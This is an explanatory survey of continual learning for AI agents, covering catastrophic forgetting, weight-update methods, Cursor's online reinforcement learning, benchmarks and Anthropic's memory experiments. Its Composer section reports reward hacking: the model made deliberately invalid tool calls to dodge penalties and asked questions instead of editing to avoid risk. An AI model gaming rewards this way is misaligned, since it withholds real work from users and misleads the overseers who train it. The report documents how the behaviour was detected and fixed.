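*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning to include preserving an agent's useful earlier abilities. Weight updates make this hard because training a network on new material can destroy what it learned before. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the expense agent computes a score for each form and enters cents if the score is positive and euros if it is negative. The weight $w_1$ counts for every form, and $w_2$ counts only for the travel form:

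$$\text{travel score} = w_1 + w_2, \qquad \text{supplier score} = w_1$$

The travel form takes cents, so its target score is 1. The supplier form takes euros, so its target is −1. Both weights start at zero, and training on the travel form alone raises each to 0.5. The agent then enters cents on the supplier form by mistake and trains only on that form. Each update moves $w_1$ halfway to its target.

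| Stage | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Travel score (should be 1) | Supplier score (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the travel form | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one update on the supplier form | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| After two updates | −0.625 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| After many updates | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| After training on both forms together | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

After one update, the agent still fills in both forms correctly. After two, it enters euros on the travel form, so a smaller change would have done less damage. The last row shows that the model could represent both rules. Training missed that solution because the error on the supplier form did not penalize changes to the travel score.

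In a language model, billions of weights each contribute to many abilities, and nobody can list all the abilities an update might affect. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luo, Yang and others in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones. Dorovatas and colleagues add that with frequent updates, training can become unstable and a network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new.

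### Four ways to limit the damage

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example above, this means training on both forms together, which produces the weights in the last row. Replay is the oldest of the standard remedies and works well in experiments, but it requires keeping the old data, and a company may not be able to keep its customers' records. A company that adapts another developer's model also lacks the original training data. Some researchers therefore have the model generate substitute examples of what it has already learned.

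A developer can instead freeze the original weights and train a small added module. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is a frozen table of weights and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers can remove the module to get the original model back exactly. While the module is active, though, it changes the model's answers on every task, so the travel form is still at risk. The harness could load one module for supplier forms and another for travel forms, but then it has to choose the right module, much as a notes system has to choose the right note.

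*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) tests a method for confining each update to the relevant knowledge. The model includes a memory layer, which is a large table of slots, and each token activates only a few of them. Before an update, the method finds the slots that the new text activates much more often than ordinary text, and trains only those. A slot that responds to supplier forms would change, while the slots for general knowledge of forms would stay the same. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89% with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The test involved short factual answers, so it provides little evidence about skills such as judging which claims an auditor will question. Dorovatas and colleagues list sparse updates among the methods still prone to catastrophic forgetting.

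Self-distillation uses the model's own outputs as training targets. The model first answers a request $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message. It then reads its answer again with the feedback in its context window, which changes the probabilities it assigns to each token. Training adjusts the model without the feedback to match the model with it, by reducing a measure of the difference between the two distributions:

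$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f)\big)$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the weights that stays fixed during the update. Suppose the model gives "118.00" a probability of 10% on the supplier form, and 95% when it can read that the form takes euros. Training pushes the 10% towards the 95%, which moves the content of a note into the weights. Where the feedback makes no difference to the model's answer, training has little to change, so other abilities should suffer less. They can still suffer, because they depend on the same weights. If the feedback is wrong, the model learns the error.

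### Training while reading

Some researchers want the model to update its weights as it processes a request. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, use "test-time learning" for methods that change a model's state with signals it receives during use. The basic step is ordinary gradient descent:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W \ell(W; x)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model did on the input $x$, the gradient $\nabla_W \ell$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. Since users rarely supply correct answers, the loss has to be computed from the input itself. In end-to-end test-time training, or TTT-E2E (Tandon and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts each next token of the text it is reading, compares its predictions with the actual tokens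 and updates part of its weights. The weights then store a compressed version of the text, so the model no longer has to compare each new token with every earlier token.

Zhoubian and colleagues list drift, instability and "objective mismatch" as the main risks of such updates. The expense agent shows how a mismatch could arise. Monday's log contains both "42.50" and "4250", and a model trained to predict the log learns to predict both. It can get better at predicting the failed attempt without getting better at avoiding the failure.

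*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a separate memory network whose weights $M$ change during use. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$, which works like a label, and a value $v_t$, the content to store under it. The loss is the memory's error when it tries to produce the value from the key, $\|M(k_t) - v_t\|^2$. With the letters adapted to the formula above, the update is

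$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient measures surprise. If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and causes no change. For example, a memory might be a single number that starts at 0 and should return 1 for a key of 1. With $\eta$ at 0.25 and the other two settings at 0, the first encounter with that key raises the number by 0.5, and the second raises it by 0.25.

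The term $\beta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over part of the previous surprise. If a surprising error message is followed by an explanation in predictable words, this term helps the memory store the explanation too. The decay $\alpha_t$ erases old content to make room. With $\alpha_t$ fixed at 0.1, 35% of a stored value would remain after ten steps without reinforcement. The model learns to set all three quantities for each token, so it can erase quickly when the subject changes and slowly when it doesn't.

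*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from one memory to many. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, and its test architecture, Hope, has a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If three blocks updated every 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, over a million tokens the first would change 10,000 times, the second 100 times and the third once. Faster blocks adapt to recent text, while slower ones keep older knowledge that the faster ones have overwritten. Dorovatas and colleagues object that an external memory network of this general kind moves catastrophic forgetting to another component rather than eliminating it.

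These methods address long inputs more directly than learning between jobs. Zhoubian and colleagues classify TTT-E2E, Titans and Nested Learning as long-term memory, meaning that information can keep influencing the model over a very long input. If the server restores the original weights for the next session, the agent loses what it learned. To keep the changes, the provider would have to store separate weights for each user or merge the updated weights into one model.

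### A model that writes its own training data

Training directly on a document often teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues asked a model questions about short passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% afterward.

SEAL has the model rewrite material before being trained on it. The model reads a passage and produces a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. The system trains a LoRA module on that text and then tests the updated model on questions about the passage. It repeats this with several self-edits for each of many passages, keeps those that led to better answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

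After two rounds of this, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with training text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, on a small set of visual puzzles, the self-edits specified how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. The updated model succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% when the self-edits came from a model that had not been trained to write them.

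In his 2025 essay, Patel imagined a model that would turn a user's general comments into practice problems and train on them, which he thought sounded very hard. SEAL does a small part of this. The model writes the practice material, but the researchers supply the questions used to judge it. SEAL also doesn't prevent forgetting, since performance on earlier passages declined as the system applied one self-edit after another. Each candidate self-edit requires a round of training and testing, which took 30 to 45 seconds even for a short passage.

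### Cursor's updates from user behaviour

Cursor retrains commercial models several times a day on its users' reactions. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab is not fully an agent, but it handles over 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion provides feedback at no extra cost.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

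$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Training uses the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

$J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward for that action. Each update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The formula holds only for actions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

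The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning a job.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for programming agents. Companies usually train such models in simulated environments, but Cursor finds it much harder to simulate the user than the computer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if there is no significant decline.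 The whole cycle takes about five hours.

When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements in quality are small, but they may add up if a company can repeat them several times a day.

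Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward function didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor detected the trend and changed the reward.

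Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. This holds only if the reward captures those complaints. A user who gets a polite question instead of an edit may answer it without complaining, and in this case Cursor's monitoring caught the problem. The delay before feedback also matters. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but an agent that works for many hours will get fewer responses, each about a complete result. Cursor expects that feedback to be clearer and is adapting its training to it.

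Niu and colleagues would not count an improvement as test-time learning if it reaches users only through a separate, offline training process. Cursor trains its models in a separate process, but users get the results the same day. In a reply to Patel's essay, a contributor to the forecast *AI 2027* predicted that companies would gradually move to adding a round of training on workplace data every week, and later every day. Cursor already moves faster than this for one product.

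### Continual learning as a service

Fallah and colleagues have built CLaaS, a prototype that would let other developers train an agent during use. It provides the same kind of chat interface that an agent's harness already uses, so a developer only has to change one line of code. The system saves each conversation and its reward in a buffer. A second processor draws random batches from the buffer, trains a LoRA module on them and loads the new module into the running model.

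Cursor has so much data that it can discard it after one use. A single deployed agent sees each situation once and can't go back to try another action, so CLaaS keeps conversations in a buffer and trains on each one repeatedly. This data becomes stale as the model changes. To partly correct for this, CLaaS compares how likely the model is to give a response now with how likely it was when it gave it, and limits the effect of large differences. In tests with one training method, results improved as Fallah and colleagues kept examples in the buffer for longer, up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. Because CLaaS deletes old examples, the buffer mostly speeds up learning and offers little long-term protection against forgetting.

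They tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Without training, the attacks cut the defender's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The model then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on an earlier group to the final score on it:

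$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\max_{j \ge k} M_{j,k} - M_{K,k}\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, and $M_{j,k}$ is the success rate on group $k$ after training on group $j$.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
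| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++, a simpler one | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Self-distillation from text feedback | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The first column is the best evidence of learning, because the final scores include scenarios from training. The success rate on unseen groups was more than twice as high with self-distillation as with examples in the context window. This result directly favours updating weights, but the alternatives tested were weak. The model did worse with added examples than with no adaptation, and Fallah and colleagues didn't compare CLaaS with a system that extracts and edits lessons, such as ACE. The forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the model could have become worse at programming without changing any score in the table.

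### One model for everyone or one for each customer

Cursor updates a single Composer model for all its users. A programmer's correction is one signal among billions of tokens, so Composer may repeat the mistake for that programmer the next day. Jackson and colleagues find that the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. This method therefore cannot learn reliably from one person's corrections. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, but have not announced any.

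A shared update spreads a useful skill to every user at once. Patel thinks this could make AI workers very different from human ones, because copies could pool what they learn in different jobs. He also expects each additional copy to add less. In a passage quoted by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he reasons that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably encounter little that the others had missed.

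Shared weights suit general skills, such as reading error messages carefully, but not facts about one customer. If one company's travel form takes amounts in cents and another's takes them in euros, a shared model trained on both would learn, at best, to check which unit a form uses. Facts like these belong in each customer's notes or in a module that only that customer's agent loads.

A service like CLaaS could give each customer a separate LoRA module, which would keep these lessons apart and preserve more than notes can. But each module would have far less data to learn from, and the provider would have to store, test and update thousands of them. It would probably also have to retrain them all whenever it released a new base model.

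Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning from deployment. Part of the appeal is economic, since a model that has absorbed frequently used information doesn't have to reread it in every session, and a small specialised model might outperform a larger general one at a narrow task. Gradient Flow expects memory and revised instructions to spread before weight updates do. A company needs answers about privacy, poisoned data, forgetting, testing and rollback before it lets a model's weights change routinely.

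### From small models to commercial ones

Most of the published methods have evidence only from models far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents.

| Method | Largest model in the main experiments | What changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | A memory network |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | Selected slots in a memory layer |
| Nested Learning (Hope) | 1.3 billion | Blocks that update at different speeds |
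| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | Part of the main network |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A LoRA module |
| CLaaS | 8 billion | A LoRA module |
| Composer | Commercial model, size not given | All weights, for all users |

A method that works at this size may not work on a model a hundred times larger. Each update would use more computation, and if forgetting grows with model size, as Luo, Yang and others found, the remedies for it would have to be more effective. But a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing, and small experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

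Cursor's results show that a company can update a commercial model every few hours and keep it working, but not that the model learns one customer's job over months, which is what Patel wants from an AI editor. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first take hold in work with high volume, high value and clear feedback. Programming fits that description. Expense claims might provide clear feedback once a company's accounts department has decided on them, but a single company would have few to train on.

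## Does stored experience improve later work?

To find out whether stored experience helps an agent, a tester has to run the same agent on the same task twice, once with its accumulated records and once without them. Comparing how quickly an agent files its first and thirtieth expense claims isn't enough, because the thirtieth may have been easier.

### Comparing an agent with itself

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this comparison. An agent works through a sequence of related problems. In a stateful run it keeps what it gathered from earlier problems, and in a stateless run it starts each problem fresh. If $r_t^{\text{sf}}$ and $r_t^{\text{sl}}$ are its rewards on problem $t$ in the two runs, the gain from experience is

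$$g_t = r_t^{\text{sf}} - r_t^{\text{sl}}$$

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The agent's general ability also largely cancels out, because both runs use the same model and harness.

Different tasks have different reward scales, and an agent that already does well without memory has little room to improve. The benchmark therefore divides the average gain by the room that was available:

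$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum possible average is 0.90. Its normalised gain is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = \frac{0.15}{0.50} = 0.30$$

The agent achieved 30% of the improvement available to it. An agent that went from 0.80 to 0.83 on the same task would also have a normalised gain of 0.30, because it could improve by only 0.10. Another 0.02 of reward would raise that agent's normalised gain to 0.50, so the measure becomes unstable when the stateless score is close to the maximum.

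An agent can have a large gain and still be bad at the task, so Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which uses GPT-5.4's stateless score as a fixed reference in place of the agent's own. An agent with a positive gain and a negative normalised reward has benefited from its experience but still does worse than GPT-5.4 does without any.

The gain also doesn't show what kind of learning took place, because an agent can outperform its stateless version either by looking up an old answer or by applying a general rule it has worked out.

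### Six tasks with something hidden to learn

Asawa and colleagues required every task to have a hidden structure that the model could not know in advance, that recurs from problem to problem, and that the agent can discover from feedback such as error messages. A sequence of ordinary test questions would not show whether stored experience helps, because a strong model can answer each one from its training. Two or three specialists in each field checked whether the task was realistic and whether experience ought to help.

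In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that has learned the layout can answer later questions with few or no queries. Halfway through, a simulated migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The benchmark's designers call this concept drift.

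The table lists all six tasks and the results for the system that led the ranking in June 2026, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window.

| Task | Problems | What the agent could learn | Effect of experience on the leading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth patterns of individual stores | Large from the third problem on |
| Monitoring a radio band | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent | Large, building steadily |
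| Querying a database | 40 | Names, layout and data formats | Clear, mainly because the stateless run often scored zero |
| Fixing software issues | 19 | Where things are in the code | Minimal |
| Playing poker | 120 | Weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy | Minimal |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Patterns across studies with inconsistent definitions | Minimal, with both runs near zero |

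The leading system's average gain comes mostly from three of the six tasks. One of these, radio monitoring, depends more on remembering than on insight. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so an agent has to keep reporting a channel it saw 20 scans ago. New channels appear, but earlier sightings remain true. The database task is a harder test because the agent must also discard old knowledge.

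In the survival task, no system found the hidden pattern, although the specialists had judged that it could be learned. Without human scores, it is hard to know how much improvement was realistic. Snorkel AI, which hosts the current leaderboard, says on its *Continual Learning Bench* page that work on human baselines is under way for some tasks.

### Full context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory. "Full context" keeps the entire history unless it outgrows the context window. In the notepad system, the model rewrites a set of notes at every turn. Claude Code and Codex each run one continuous conversation and compact it when necessary. As described earlier, Mem0 stores extracted facts and ACE keeps an itemised playbook. The June columns come from the paper, and the November column from a late November copy of the leaderboard, which still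 listed only the same twelve systems.

| Model | System | Reward, June (%) | Gain, June (%) | Gain, November (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
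| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full context | 10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 8.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15.2 |

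Plain full context had the highest gain in June, at 25.4%, but that result used a different model from ACE, which ran only on GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, full context gained 20.1% and ACE gained 8.6%. ACE cost more than three times as much and was the most expensive system overall. On one task, subtracting gain from reward on the leaderboard gives a stateless score of about 19.8 for every system. Full context with GPT-5.4 raised that score to 46.2, while ACE finished at 19.8, so its playbook made practically no difference on that task.

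Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for ACE and, with two of the three models, for the notepad. With the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained slightly more than full context. The table does not support the conclusion for Mem0, which, with the same model and at the same cost, matched full context's gain in June and exceeded it in November. Full context earned more reward in June, but the margins of error were 9.1 and 6.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Claude Code also had larger gains on sales forecasting (65.1%) and the database task (43.6%) than any full-context system.

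Small differences in the ranking mean little. Most systems completed five runs of each task, sometimes with the problems in a different order, but Codex completed only one run of each. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 doubled between the paper and the November leaderboard. The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of memory. With full context, the gain ranged from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained more from experience than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

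The sequences were also short enough that much of an agent's history could stay in its context window, as with LoCoMo. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that deployed agents may run for far longer. They tested no methods that update the model's weights.

### Anthropic's experiments with notes

Anthropic reported more favourable results for memory in *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026. The study counts only knowledge from experience that Claude keeps between sessions as memory, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the work. This definition excludes learning within one conversation, compaction and changes to the weights.

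One of the experiments used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. Under the benchmark's scoring, Opus 5.5's two averages would correspond to about 2.4 and 5.2 queries out of 15. Nobody can save more than the whole budget, so the maximum is at most 1, and the normalised gain is at least

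$$\frac{0.838 - 0.655}{1 - 0.655} \approx 0.53$$

The figure for Sonnet 5.5 is the same to two decimal places. These controlled comparisons of each model with itself show a larger gain than the 43.6% that Claude Code achieved on this task in June. But the models are newer and the form of memory is different, so the increase can't be credited to the notes alone.

The models also differed in what they wrote down. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that the earlier Sonnet 4.6 recorded only unverified guesses about why its answers had failed. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle, and its memory contained rules it had tested, earlier answers and warnings about traps. If the expense agent worked this way, it would try an entry in cents before writing the rule, instead of only noting that "amounts may need to be in cents".

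### Two games of Pokémon and one wrong note

Anthropic also gave Claude models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player collects badges by beating opponents. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes two games at around step 10,000. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and had written nearly a million characters of notes, in 413 files and 225 folders. Claude Fable 5 had four badges and had written about 43,000 characters in ten files.

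Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object or character. Many of these notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 mostly recorded things that the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't write down its money or position, because it could see both on the screen. By 杨's account, Opus 5.5 finished the whole game with short notes that it kept up to date.

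Anthropic attributes Fable 5's lead to its choice of notes, but the comparison can't show this. More than a year of general progress separates the two models, and Fable 5 might have won four badges even if it had kept notes the way Sonnet 3.7 did, or kept none. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that there was only one game per model. Running each model several times without its notes folder would have separated the effect of the notes from the model's skill at the game.

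A second Pokémon experiment held the model constant and changed a note. The player has to cross a cave from west to east. A building near the western entrance heals the player's creatures, but Claude had recorded it on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming, the offline review of stored notes, on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the verbatim log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

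This is again a single case on each side, so it doesn't establish how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones. It is still more informative than the badge count, because the wrong note explains the wrong turn. It also depended on the session log.

In another experiment, Anthropic varied the instructions about what to record. Qubit reports that the more advanced models did better when told only that they could take notes for later tasks. 杨 adds that telling models to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory. A developer's rule such as "write down every rejected claim" could have the same effect, because it leaves out the procedures that worked.

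### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

The largest experiment tested whether an agent could organise existing records into something more useful. Anthropic took about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki of interlinked pages over 128 successive sessions. A model then answered 25 questions, and graders scored each answer against a list of criteria.

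| What the model could use | Share of criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search of the documents | 53 |
| Wiki and search together | 61 |

These figures come from Qubit and IT之家, which differ by one point on the score for search alone. The wiki improved greatly as the agents worked on it, but after 128 sessions it was still no better than a search of the original documents. It was most useful when added to search, raising the score by eight points and saving about 20,000 tokens per question. The test had only 25 questions, so a few answers could account for much of that rise.

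Building the wiki also took computation. If the agents read every document once, they read 420 million tokens, and it would take about 21,000 questions to save that many, not counting the tokens used for writing and revising. The agents may have read much less. Even so, a company that asks a few hundred questions a year might do better with search alone.

Stored experience helps most with questions that require combining several sources. In a test with documents about company mergers, a model with its own wiki answered 87% of such questions correctly, compared with 73% for direct search, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually contained the answer. This makes sense because direct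 search can find a single document without help from a wiki, whereas questions that span several documents benefit from connections already made when the wiki was written.

Anthropic reported comparisons of memory with no memory, uncorrected notes and document search, but none with full context. Full context was impossible for the wiki, whose documents would fill a million-token window 420 times. It was practical for the database task, since Asawa and colleagues had done it with the same 40 questions. Anthropic's scores therefore show that notes are much better than starting from nothing, but not whether Opus 5.5 would have scored just as well by rereading its earlier sessions.

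### Lessons that deteriorate with rewriting

Revising a store, as dreaming does, can improve it or damage it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly turns records of past work into general lessons. They used visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program generated the puzzles from known families of rules, so the researchers could supply correct solutions and trace which lessons the model had confused.

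The clearest test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model received correct solutions, rewrote its lessons as it worked through the solutions, and then attempted the puzzles with those lessons in its context window. The experiment ran ten times.

| | Average success (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 round of consolidation | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
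| After 10 rounds | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

After ten rounds, the model scored 20 percentage points lower than with no memory, even though it had studied correct solutions. Part of the fall in the last column may come from Zhang and colleagues choosing puzzles that the model had already solved without memory. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model might also have failed a few on a fresh attempt without memory. But this selection can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model was using its lessons in both cases.

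A smaller experiment shows that the rewriting caused the problem, not the evidence. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved every time, a model that drew its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. According to the paper's abstract, the model then failed 54% of the puzzles, but according to the body of the paper, it still solved roughly 54%.

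The same pattern appeared in more ordinary tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, lessons extracted with Agent Workflow Memory from 8 examples let a small model complete 32 of 50 purchases. With lessons from 128 examples, it completed 10, the same as with no memory. Full records of the same examples did not become less useful as more were added. In a game of simulated science experiments, performance peaked after about 20 updates and then declined. On household chores, updating lessons in batches led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than drawing lessons from the whole collection at once.

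Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. A model may group experiences that look similar but follow different rules. For example, the expense agent might file the travel form and the supplier form together under "claims". It may also drop the condition under which a lesson applies, such as the name of the form. If it sees many near-identical cases, it may write a lesson that fits only those. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so a small error can spread into later lessons. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because the set of tasks stays the same and the old knowledge becomes distorted instead of fading.

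The decline also occurred in newer models. In one test, agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their memory.

| Success (%) | No memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues say that every model ended at or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that score. The middle column also makes the decline look somewhat larger than it was, since the highest of many measurements usually includes some luck. GPT-5.5 had very little to gain and still ended ten points down.

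### Keeping the original records

The simplest protection against a faulty lesson is to keep the record it came from. In another version of the puzzle experiment, a model could keep a raw solution, delete an entry or consolidate several entries into a lesson at each step. It mostly kept the raw solutions, and it was about twice as accurate as a model that had to consolidate everything. A model with consolidation turned off entirely did just as well.

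Lessons drawn from past work sometimes helped more than the raw records. On AppWorld, the test with simulated applications, an open-weight Qwen model completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with the full logs and 76% with an ACE playbook built using correct answers. With a playbook built without those answers, it completed 65%, so in this case the model needed reliable feedback to write useful lessons. With the weaker GPT-5 Mini, even the playbook built using correct answers lowered the score from 14% to 10%, while the full logs raised it to 23%.

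*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) makes a stronger case for raw records. Kumar reports that an agent which searches its own event log with database queries matches or beats specialised memory systems on the main memory benchmarks, and does better as the underlying model improves. He also found that dreaming gave no benefit beyond the logs when the model was strong. He explains this by saying that extraction requires guessing what a future task will need. The results come from a post by his company, Hatchery, which proposes a design built on such a log.

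Anthropic's wiki experiment suggests the opposite, since organised pages added eight points to search. The two findings may still be compatible if most benchmark questions can be answered from one place in the log. Zhang and colleagues also concede that raw records can't be a permanent solution, because they grow without limit and individual cases don't combine into a general skill by themselves.

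### Revising what has changed

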